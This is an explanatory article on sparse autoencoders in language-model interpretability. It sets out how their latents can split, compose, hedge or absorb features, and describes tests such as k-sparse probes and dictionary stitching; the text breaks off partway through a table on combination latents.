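# Feature splitting, composition and hedging in sparse autoencoders: causes, tests and remedies

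## What a sparse autoencoder is trained to do and how it can misrepresent features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts a person can understand. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does from its internal workings. Ideally, each hidden unit of an SAE represents one concept, but many do not, and the ways they fail look so similar that the literature often treats them as one problem.

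### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called activations. This list can be treated as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a layer with 512 neurons, so its activations for each token are a point in a 512-dimensional space.

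The list is hard to interpret neuron by neuron, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A single neuron in that layer responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). In this explanation, each feature of the input, such as "this text is in French", has its own direction in the space. When the feature is present, the activation moves along that direction, and when several features are present the movements add up. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.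 Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, a reading along one of them also picks up a little of the other features present. This is called interference.

Features that share a dimension can interfere very rarely. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which one feature takes positive values and the other negative values along a single dimension. The sign shows which feature is present, and the two interfere only when both occur at once. If each is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, that happens on one input in ten thousand. Elhage and colleagues found similar arrangements in networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as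 two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Researchers now dispute whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the vision model that supplied much of the early evidence, and that most neurons in current models are understandable as they stand. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output, whereas earlier work had mostly examined what makes them fire. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Replying to Cammarata in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged.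 Across 23 open models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them, with the number rising about twentyfold from the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model.

The dispute bears on whether anyone needs an SAE. It matters less to someone who already has one, because some of the failures do not depend on superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that absorption, for example, appears even with two features whose directions are orthogonal.

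### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE takes in an activation $a$ and returns an approximation $\hat{a}$. Between the two lies a hidden layer, which is usually much wider than the activation: Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 hidden units on their 512 neurons. Each hidden unit is a latent, and the number of latents is the width of the dictionary. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, write the two halves of the computation as

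$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed vector $b_{\text{dec}}$, a baseline common to all activations, and multiplies the result by $W_{\text{enc}}$. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is one latent's encoder direction, and the multiplication measures how far the activation points in that direction. The latent's own bias, an entry of $b_{\text{enc}}$, raises or lowers this value. The encoder then applies a nonlinearity $\sigma$, typically a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The resulting vector $f$ lists how strongly each latent fires, and on any one input most entries should be zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's decoder direction. The decoder scales each direction by its latent's activation, sums the results,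 and adds the baseline back.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make this loss small:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \hat{a} - a \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f) + \alpha R$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity among the latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much error is worth accepting for less activity. The third, which standard L1 SAEs usually leave out, keeps latents from falling permanently silent. Four ways of enforcing sparsity are in common use:

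- L1 makes $S(f)$ the sum of the latents' activations, so all activity adds to the loss.
- TopK keeps the *K* strongest latents on each input, sets the others to zero and needs no penalty term.
- BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch, *K* per input on average, so some inputs get more latents than others.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and outputs zero below it.

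Whatever the method, the average number of latents active on one input goes by the name L0.

A latent is a part of the SAE, while a feature is a property that the latents should recover. Many papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, use "feature" for both, which makes it hard to ask whether latents match features.

Nothing in the loss guarantees that an SAE's latents match the model's features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the underlying model. The sparsity term reflects a guess that the description with the fewest active parts also has the right parts. This guess can be badly wrong even when reconstruction is fairly good. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and SAEs with the same number of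 latents. In one setting, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the data, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction).

### Splitting, composition, hedging and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several more specific latents in a larger SAE replace one latent from a smaller SAE. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives the example of punctuation. A small SAE may have one latent for all punctuation marks, while a larger one may have separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, but none for punctuation in general. The general direction is then represented only as part of the specific latents' decoder directions.

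Composition occurs when one latent represents a combination of features that could each have had its own latent. The standard example is a single latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". A red triangle then needs one active latent instead of two, even though colour and shape may be independent in the model.

Hedging happens when a feature has no latent of its own and the latent of a correlated feature partly represents it. For example, a narrow dictionary might have a latent for Christmas but none for December. Texts that mention one often mention the other, so the average reconstruction error falls if the Christmas latent also adds a little of the December feature to the reconstruction whenever it fires. The reconstruction term of the loss causes this mixing, even without a sparsity penalty.

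Absorption requires a parent feature and a child feature, where the child is present only when the parent is. For example, "comma" is a child of "punctuation mark", and the word "short" is a child of "starts with S". When absorption happens, the parent's latent does not activate on some inputs where the parent is present, and a child's latent supplies the parent's direction instead.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known case, which comes from an SAE in Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Latent 6510 in this SAE appears to detect tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, a measure that counts both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, is 0.81. But it does not fire on the token "short", although the model can spell the word. Latent 1085 fires there instead, and it responds to little besides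 variants of "short". Someone who looked only at the inputs on which latent 6510 fires most strongly would miss the gap.

The gap makes the loss smaller. On "short" the activation contains two directions, one for starting with S and one for the word itself. A faithful dictionary fires two latents, say at strength 1 each, for an L1 penalty of 2. Now let the "short" latent write back both directions and keep the S latent off. The reconstruction is exactly as good, and the penalty is 1. Shi and colleagues set out the cases in between. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that parent and child are both present, $p_{10}$ the probability that the parent is present alone, and $\delta$ the fraction of the parent's contribution that has moved into the child's latent. The expected penalty is

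$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, while the reconstruction stays perfect throughout.

The formula lets decoder directions grow longer as they take on more features. SAEs often hold them to unit length, in which case the combined latent has to fire at $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, which is still less than 2. TopK has no sparsity penalty to reduce, but silencing the S latent frees one of the *K* places for another latent. Shi and colleagues note that the argument covers only one family of solutions, so it doesn't prove that the best solution overall is an absorbing one. It does show that training can move away from the faithful dictionary while lowering the loss at every step.

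### How the names became entangled

The term "feature splitting" comes from Bricken and colleagues. A year later, *A is for Absorption* described feature absorption as a "problematic variant" of splitting. Chanin and colleagues also found a harmless variant in another Gemma Scope SAE, which had one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Both latents were easy to identify, and together they covered the concept, so a user loses little. The S latent, by contrast, is misleading because it appears to cover a whole concept but covers only part of it.

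Later work by Bussmann and colleagues presents splitting, absorption and composition as related results of optimising for sparsity, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* and *Tree SAE* (2026) list much the same failures. *C²R* (2026) goes further and treats splitting and absorption as a single phenomenon, redundancy between latents. It measures how far two latents share a feature with a number α, which is 1 for both splitting and full absorption and below 1 for partial absorption. A separate paper introduced hedging, which has a different cause.

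Complete absorption would produce a split concept. If specific latents took over every word that starts with S, the general latent would have nothing left to fire on. The distinction is still useful for diagnosis. When a concept is split, the user can see that the general latent is missing and can collect the specific ones. With absorption, a plausible general latent remains, and its strongest examples don't show that it fails to fire on some words it should cover. A paper that reports less "splitting" may have measured either, so it helps to check which one it counted.

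### What counts as a failure depends on the reference

Whether a latent is wrong depends on what it should represent. "Red triangle" is a poor latent if red and triangle are the right parts, but a good one if the model treats red triangles as a distinct category. Similarly, the separate latents for "l" and "L" are a case of splitting if the reference is the single property "starts with the letter L", but they are correct if the reference has one property for each case. Researchers use three kinds of reference: synthetic data whose features they chose, probes, and the units that the model itself uses.

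With synthetic data, the true features are known because the experimenter chooses them. The experimenter picks the feature directions and how often each feature occurs, adds up the directions of those present in each input, and trains an SAE on the sums. In their absorption paper, Chanin and colleagues used four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space, one present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, and gave the SAE four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. Then they let the second feature occur only together with the first, at the same overall rate as before. The first feature's latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second feature's latent added both directions to the reconstruction. The latents for the two independent features remained correct. This is strong evidence that co-occurrence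 caused the error in the synthetic data, but we have no list of a language model's true features, so nobody can check directly how closely the synthetic setup resembles a real model.

For a real model, the common substitute is a linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on labeled activations to predict, for example, whether a token starts with S. A k-sparse probe can read only *k* of the SAE's latents, so its accuracy shows how much of the concept those latents carry. Both kinds of probe require someone to name the concept in advance, and a successful probe shows only that the information is readable, not that the model uses it.

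A high probe score does not always show that the model learned anything. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and colleagues of transformers trained on chess games. A probe for castling rights scored 0.89 on a network with random weights, because castling rights correlate with the move number and notation. In the same study, the probes fell below an F1 of 0.95 on 6 of 15 strategic concepts, and the SAEs did worst on those concepts. Without the probes, one might have blamed the SAEs for missing something that the model barely represents.

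Interpretability ultimately aims to find the third reference, the units that the model itself computes with, but these are the hardest of the three to identify. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. This matters in practice because, in the punctuation example, the missing general category may be the one the model uses.

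Evidence about such units comes from interventions. For the token "short", Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured how strongly the model still favoured the correct first letter over the others. Shi and colleagues report that zeroing latent 1085 lowered this score by more than 6 points, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's "starts with S" direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The probe and the intervention therefore both indicate that, on this token, the "short" latent carries the first letter and the model relies on it. This is strong evidence, but it covers only one latent in one dictionary, and most claims about SAEs in trained models rest on weaker evidence.

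### When the model itself merges features

One objection to calling mixed latents errors is that an SAE should describe the model, and the model itself may mix the features. In that case, a latent that represents the mixture describes the model accurately, and an SAE that separated the features would add a distinction that the model lacks.

Models can merge correlated features into a single direction. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on pairs of features that always occur together but vary independently in strength. If there was room, the network gave the two features in a pair directions at right angles. With less room, it placed them side by side. When even that raised the loss too much, it collapsed them. For correlated features $a$ and $b$, it kept the single direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and discarded $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, which distinguishes them. In an experiment with three such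 pairs, all the features kept their own directions when they were present on no more than about 5% of inputs. At rates between roughly 25% and 50%, all three pairs had collapsed. No SAE trained on that layer could recover $a$ and $b$ separately, because the layer no longer contains the difference between them.

Milder forms of mixing may be more common. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained an autoencoder to compress records of which of 10,000 frequent words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. They found that overlap between feature directions was often useful, whereas the older account treats it as noise for the network to filter out. Words that tend to occur together received directions that point partly the same way, so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The effect was strongest when the compression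 was tight or when training penalised large weights, as language model training commonly does.

This means that the Christmas latent in the earlier example may lean towards December because of hedging, or because the model's own representation of Christmas does. We can't determine which from the angle between the Christmas and December directions alone.

Shi and colleagues conclude that calling a merged latent an error requires a stated target, and evidence about the model's own representation besides the dictionary's reconstruction. One can start gathering that evidence by training a probe to tell $a$ from $b$ on inputs where only one of them occurs, or to read their separate strengths if they always occur together. If no probe can do this, the distinction is absent from the layer, or at least from any form that type of probe can read, and the merged latent is as good a description as one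 could expect. If a probe succeeds, the layer contains the distinction. To test whether later layers use it, one can shift the activation along the direction that separates $a$ from $b$ and observe the output. If the model then behaves as though $a$ had replaced $b$, it treats the two as separate, and the merged latent misdescribes it. If the output doesn't change, the merged latent still misses a distinction the probe can read, but it may correctly describe how the model uses the information.

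## Splitting: why wider dictionaries divide a latent, and how to test for it

Bricken and colleagues first described splitting after training SAEs of several widths on their 512-neuron layer. The narrowest, with 512 latents, had a single latent for base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. That latent seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, three latents covered the same strings. One fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third had no obvious pattern, but when the researchers decoded the strings on which it fired most strongly, they found ordinary text.

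They interpreted such splits as discoveries. They conjectured that a model has clusters of similar features whose directions are separated by small angles. A narrow dictionary would cover each cluster with one latent, and a wider one would separate the members. If this is right, the exact width matters little, and a narrow dictionary is a usable summary of a wide one.

Their best evidence came from the model's predictions. The latent for digits in base64 favoured another digit as the next token much less than the latent for letters did, which makes sense because the tokenizer merges two adjacent digits into one token. Similarly, a narrower dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which made general words such as "denominator" more likely. A wider one had a latent for "the" in machine learning text, which favoured "dataset", and another for "the" in algebra, which favoured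 "quotient". An SAE's loss doesn't include the model's predictions, so these differences are unlikely to be artefacts of the loss.

Widening a dictionary can also add concepts that were missing altogether. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in which a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller SAE did not represent. So some of the extra latents in a wider dictionary may be pieces of old latents, and others may represent new concepts.

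### Why the general latent disappears

Suppose that punctuation marks make up 10% of all tokens: 5% are commas, 4% are periods and 1% are question marks. No token is two of these at once. A dictionary can cover them in three ways:

| Latents for punctuation | Number of latents | Average number active per token | What the reconstruction contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 1 | 0.10 | that the token is punctuation |
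| General and three specific | 4 | 0.20 | that, and which mark it is |
| Three specific only | 3 | 0.10 | that, and which mark it is |

In the last row, each specific latent's decoder direction includes the general punctuation direction, so the reconstruction is exactly as good as with four latents. Adding the general latent would double the activity and take up a place in the dictionary without improving the reconstruction.

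The reconstruction term alone favours the specific latents once there is room for them, because going from one general latent to three specific ones reduces the error and leaves the activity at 0.10. The sparsity term then removes the general latent. Holding decoder directions to unit length weakens this effect, as it does for absorption, but doesn't reverse it. If the general and specific directions are equally long and at right angles, removing the general latent still lowers the average L1 penalty from 0.20 to 0.14.

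The same example suggests an order in which latents split off. Say the general latent writes back only the common direction, and the direction peculiar to each mark has length 1. A latent for commas then removes 0.05 from the average squared error, one for periods 0.04 and one for question marks 0.01. With few latents available, training reduces the error most by giving commas their own latent and leaving the other marks to the general one. If the general latent then stops firing on commas, this is absorption. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for words that refer to girls and women, including names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

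### More latents than categories

The punctuation example assumes that the three specific categories exist. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that a dictionary may divide a latent even when no such categories exist.

Makelov and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences in which two names appear and one of them appears again, such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the keys to". The model should continue with "Anna". One property it uses for this is whether the name that occurs once comes first or second. The researchers first built a labelled reference dictionary. For each of the property's two values, they averaged the activations of all sentences with that value to get a direction. Replacing one direction with the other changed the model's answer as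 it should in more than 80% of cases, so two directions are enough to control the property.

The SAEs they trained on the same kind of sentence used far more than two latents. In one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), the SAEs spread the property over ten or more. Each latent fired on a small group of sentences with the same order of names. The groups hardly overlapped, and the researchers could find no meaning in them. SAEs trained from other random starting points, or on other sentences, found similar latents more often than chance would predict, which is evidence against overfitting to a particular sample.

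Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen in a synthetic experiment. They drew points in 100 dimensions from two round Gaussian clouds centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ has length 2. The clouds overlap so little that over 95% of points can be assigned to the correct cloud. The obvious dictionary has two latents, one pointing at each centre. For each sparsity weight $\lambda$, they searched for the best version of this dictionary by varying the encoder's strength and bias.

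They then built a dictionary with 1,000 latents without training it. They drew 1,000 random points from the same two clouds, scaled them, and used them as encoder directions. The decoder directions were the same vectors at unit length, and all latents shared one bias. After they tuned the scale, this dictionary had a lower total loss than the best two-latent one at every $\lambda$ they tested, up to the point where the two-latent dictionary hardly fired. More data would not change this result, because they fixed the construction in advance and estimated its average loss over the whole distribution. When they trained SAEs with many latents on these points, the SAEs also ended up using many of their latents.

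The geometry helps explain the result. A point's squared distance from the origin averages 104, with 4 coming from the position of the cloud's centre and 100 from random scatter. Identifying the right cloud every time therefore accounts for less than 4% of what the dictionary has to reconstruct. A thousand random directions can capture some of the scatter because, for most points, a few of them happen to align roughly with it.

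This is an extreme case, since a real category's members probably vary less and in more orderly ways. But it shows that ten latents where there used to be one are not evidence of ten categories, and that finding the same ten in a second training run doesn't settle the matter. The base64 split was convincing because people could say what each part responded to, and because the parts affected the model's predictions differently. A split that meets neither condition may only be a way for the SAE to lower its loss when encoding scatter. Makelov and colleagues also caution that the two-valued property may not be part of the sparsest description of the model's activations. In that case, the SAE is working as trained, and the mistake was to expect it to recover that property.

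### Counting the parts with a k-sparse probe

To find out whether a dictionary has split a particular concept, one can check how many latents a classifier needs to recognise it. Chanin and colleagues did this for the first letters of words in their absorption paper:

1. Collect activations for tokens with a known label, such as "starts with L", and set 20% aside for testing.
2. Run the SAE on them and train a logistic regression on all the latents at once, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero.
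3. Rank the latents by the size of their weights.
4. Train a new probe on the top latent alone, then on the top two, and so on up to 15. Record the F1 score of each on the test tokens.
5. Whenever one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, count it as another part of the split.

The Gemma Scope SAE with separate latents for "l" and "L" is an example of a positive result. It comes from layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B and has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. The two latents are numbers 7112 and 7657. F1 rose sharply for L when the probe could read two latents instead of one, but stayed almost level for N. Chanin and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.03 after looking at cases like this, in which real splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

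They ran the test on Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and found more splits per letter at lower L0. This fits the punctuation example, where the general latent's only drawback is extra activity, which matters more under a tighter limit on activity. They also found that at low L0 the best single latent for a letter tends to be precise but miss many cases, so a second latent can add more.

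Some arithmetic shows what the threshold can detect. Assume that every part fires only on true examples and that no two parts overlap. Precision is then 1, and a set of latents that covers a share $r$ of the examples has

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

In the punctuation example, the comma latent covers half the cases and scores 0.67. Adding the period latent raises the score to 0.95, and adding the question mark latent raises it to 1. All three count as parts, but the question mark latent passes the threshold by only 0.02. In general, the latent that completes a concept has to cover about 6% of the concept's examples to pass.

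This limit helps keep absorption out of the count, since a single word such as "short" makes up far less than 6% of the words that start with S. But it also means the test can miss the most thorough splits. If 100 latents each cover 1% of a concept, the second raises F1 by only 0.02, so the test finds no split. The first latent's F1 is then also only 0.02, and comparing it with the F1 of a linear probe on the full activations reveals the problem. It therefore helps to look at the whole curve of F1 from one latent to 15 and compare its end with the linear probe's score. If the curve levels off well below that score, either the concept is spread over many small latents or the SAE has lost part of it.

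The test also uses only one dictionary, whereas splitting is a difference between two. A jump in F1 shows that several latents share a concept, but not that a narrower SAE would have had one latent for it.

### When a split does harm

The split between "l" and "L" does little harm, because anyone who wants "starts with L" can use both latents. A split can even help, since someone tracing how a model handles encoded data would rather have the three base64 latents than the single one.

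The position property in GPT-2 is scattered across latents, and no one can name the parts. The only way to list them all is to test latents against labels, and someone with labels could train a probe instead. Changing the property also takes more work. In the labeled dictionary, Makelov and colleagues exchanged one direction for another. With SAEs trained on the name sentences, they removed or added up to six latents, and with SAEs trained on general web text, they often had to change 32 or more before they saw a clear effect. Splitting may not account for all of this difference, since the SAEs also reconstructed the activations less well.

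We also can't tell from a lower loss which splits are useful. As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. These were much worse for editing than ordinary SAEs trained on the same sentences, so the learned directions do carry usable structure. But the frozen SAEs did about as well as the SAEs trained on web text.

Useless parts may also take the place of useful latents. The activations in the same attention head also carry the repeated name, "Tom" in the example, and the model uses it. The SAEs found a latent for nearly all of the 216 names in the data in the role of "Anna", but for no more than 22 in the role of "Tom", even when the dictionary had 8,192 latents and the labeled dictionary needed only about 500. The same SAE dictionaries used ten or more latents for a two-valued property. Makelov and colleagues attribute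 the difference between the roles to the slightly shorter directions of the repeated names. When they shrank the directions of the "Anna" names, more "Tom" names received latents. The experiment doesn't show that less splitting would have had the same effect.

Even a tidy split can mislead researchers if the model itself uses the general category. A researcher tracing a computation that depends on "punctuation mark" will then find many specific latents with nearly identical effects, and may mistake one rule for several. One can test for this by removing the general direction from each specific latent and checking whether the latents still have different effects on the output.

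### Stitching two dictionaries together

The k-sparse probe needs a concept and labels. SAE stitching needs neither, but it does need a second SAE of a different width, trained on the same layer of the same model. Bussmann and Leask (2024), in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, introduced the method, and Leask and colleagues developed it further. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, each twice as wide as the one before, from 768 latents to 98,304. The procedure for any two of them is as follows:

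1. For each latent in the larger SAE, compute the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and every decoder direction in the smaller SAE, and keep the highest value.
2. If this value is below a threshold, call the latent novel. If it is above, call it a reconstruction latent.
3. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE one at a time, with their encoder and decoder directions unchanged, and measure the reconstruction error.
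4. Link every pair of latents, one from each SAE, whose similarity is above the threshold. The links form groups.
5. For each group, take the smaller SAE's latents out and put the larger SAE's latents in.

At the end of step 5, the smaller SAE has turned into the larger one. Adding novel latents raises L0 because more latents can fire, while swapping groups generally lowers it.

The groups show what happened to each latent in the smaller SAE. If one latent from the smaller SAE links to one from the larger, both SAEs have learned the same latent. For example, the latents for the word "with" in the two narrowest SAEs have a similarity of 0.99. If one latent from the smaller SAE links to several in the larger, it has split. Several latents from the smaller SAE linked to a single one in the larger suggest composition, which Leask and colleagues later studied with meta-SAEs.

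For the GPT-2 SAEs they set the threshold at 0.7, roughly where adding a latent stops reducing the error and starts increasing it. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* gives the counts for the step from 768 to 1,536 latents:

| Latents of the larger SAE | Adding the latent lowers the error | Adding the latent raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (similarity up to 0.7) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (above 0.7) | 281 | 598 |

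Adding a reconstruction latent should raise the error, because the smaller SAE already outputs the same direction and the stitched SAE now outputs it twice. As expected, 96% of the novel latents lower the error. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. However, about a third of the reconstruction latents also lower the error. Some of these presumably add detail that the old latent lacked. Others may only compensate for the known tendency of L1 training to make latents fire too weakly, since a second copy can make up the shortfall.

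The threshold doesn't carry over from one model to another. Leask and colleagues found it near 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 33,000 latents, where a threshold of 0.7 would misclassify many reconstruction latents as novel. The threshold therefore needs to be measured first for each new pair of SAEs, by adding a sample of latents one at a time and finding where the effect on the error changes sign.

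Bussmann and colleagues, crediting Leask and colleagues, write that only a third of the larger SAE's latents are novel when the dictionary width doubles. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* gives a similar share, 35%, in its summary. However, for the only doubling with a published count, from 768 to 1,536 latents, both accounts of stitching report 657 novel latents, or 43%. One-third is therefore a rough general figure.

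Either number can also make splitting look more common than it is. A doubled dictionary that kept every old latent and used every additional one for something new would still be only 50% novel. In the doubling from 768 latents, the 657 novel latents amount to 86% of the 768 added. The other 879 include the old latents found again. If each old latent has at least one counterpart, only 111 are left over as extra pieces. The true number may be higher, because some old latents may have no counterpart. Even if only one-third of a doubled dictionary were novel, that would amount to two-thirds of the added latents.

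Some of the apparent novelty in a wider dictionary is noise. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7, so about 6% counted as novel even without a wider dictionary.

The reconstruction latents mainly improve sparsity, but they also reduce error. Adding all 657 novel latents lowered the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, from 2.72 to roughly 2.45. The larger SAE's error is 2.22, so the swaps must account for the rest, even though most of them raise the error slightly when made one at a time. To test a dictionary without the swaps, Bussmann and Leask combined novel latents from several widths and retrained the decoder. With 40,214 latents, this dictionary reconstructed better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But a smaller version with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, against 44 for an ordinary SAE of about that width.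 SAEs with more active latents generally reconstruct better, so the lower error doesn't prove that the combined dictionary is superior. The difference in L0 does show how much the finer latents reduce the number of active latents.

### Latents that cover a curved feature

So far each feature has been a single direction, but some features may need several dimensions. The usual example is the days of the week, which a model can arrange in a circle, and a circle needs two dimensions. A feature whose values form a curve or surface like this is called a feature manifold, and it has no single correct number of latents.

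In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained L1-penalised SAEs on points from a circle. Each latent fired on one arc. Adding latents shortened the arcs and slightly lowered the loss, until the loss levelled off at several dozen latents.

Adding latents lowers the L1 penalty for points on the circle that lie between them. With four latents at right angles, a point halfway between two adjacent latents needs both, at a combined strength of 1.41. With eight latents the combined strength falls to 1.08, and with 24 it falls to 1.01, so each increase in width reduces the penalty by less than the one before. The circle stays the same, and the extra latents don't correspond to any new categories.

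The worry is that a common manifold could take latents away from rarer features. To study this, Michaud and colleagues treat training as the division of a budget of $N$ latents. Feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, which leave a loss $L_i(n_i)$ whenever it occurs. The best division minimises

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

If every feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, one latent is enough to represent it, and a second adds nothing. The best dictionary then gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features. Michaud and colleagues note that this agrees with what Templeton and colleagues observed in their SAEs, which acquired latents for concepts roughly in order of frequency.

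For manifolds, suppose that the loss falls gradually, as $L_i(n_i) = n_i^{-\beta}$, and that features become rarer as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. In the best division, one more latent must be worth the same wherever it goes, which gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, latents quickly cover the manifolds, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, a fixed share of the latents goes to the most common manifolds however wide the dictionary becomes, and this number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a dictionary ten times as wide has latents for only about 6.3 times as many features.

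A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were simple directions. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

Whether trained SAEs waste latents on this scale is an open question, because nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real model. The calculation also assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy orthogonal subspaces, and absorption violates the first assumption. The most reassuring evidence comes from another of their experiments, in which the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction. The SAEs did not cover the manifold with ever more latents, and the loss levelled off early.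 If features in real models also vary in strength, manifolds may take up few latents.

Two signs help identify a covered manifold in a trained dictionary. Many latents on a surface of few dimensions must lie close together, so neighbouring decoder directions should have cosine similarities near 1. On a circle with 24 evenly spaced latents, neighbours have a similarity of 0.97. The other sign is joint firing, which a reader proposed as a test in a comment on *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. If the pieces of a split latent almost never fire on the same token, they are alternatives, like commas and question marks. If they often fire together in varying proportions, they span a shared space, as red, green and blue span the space of colours.

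Stitching can mislead here if one relies on the cosine threshold alone. For example, if a feature fills the surface of a sphere in three dimensions, a narrow dictionary with six latents, one in each direction along the three axes, can already reconstruct every point. A latent that a wider SAE places midway between three of them has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 to each, so the threshold of 0.7 marks it as novel. Adding it to the narrow dictionary correctly shows that it isn't novel, because the stitched reconstruction overshoots and the error rises.

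## Composition: latents that stand for combinations, and how to test for it

When stitching links a latent to several latents in a narrower dictionary, that latent may be a combination of them. Leask and colleagues use the example of coloured shapes to explain how training can produce such combinations.

Suppose a model represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). Each colour and each shape has its own direction of length 1, the six directions are at right angles, and every input shows one shape in one colour. A dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, or nine, one for each coloured shape. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the first uses two active latents per input and the second uses only one.

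The L1 penalty is also lower with the nine combination latents, by the same arithmetic as in absorption. For a red triangle, the penalty is 2 with separate "red" and "triangle" latents, but $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, with a single "red triangle" latent that has a unit-length decoder direction.

An SAE's encoder can detect a combination even though it has only one layer. An encoder direction that is the sum of the red and triangle directions gives 2 on a red triangle, 1 on a red circle or a blue triangle, and 0 on a blue circle. A bias of −1 then leaves the latent active only on red triangles.

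Composition can merge features such as colour and shape even if they are fully independent, as long as they are often present on the same input. Absorption and hedging, in contrast, both depend on correlated features.

### When combinations pay

With $m$ colours and $n$ shapes, separate latents take up $m + n$ places in the dictionary and combinations take up $m \times n$:

| Colours | Shapes | Separate latents | Combination latents |
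|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
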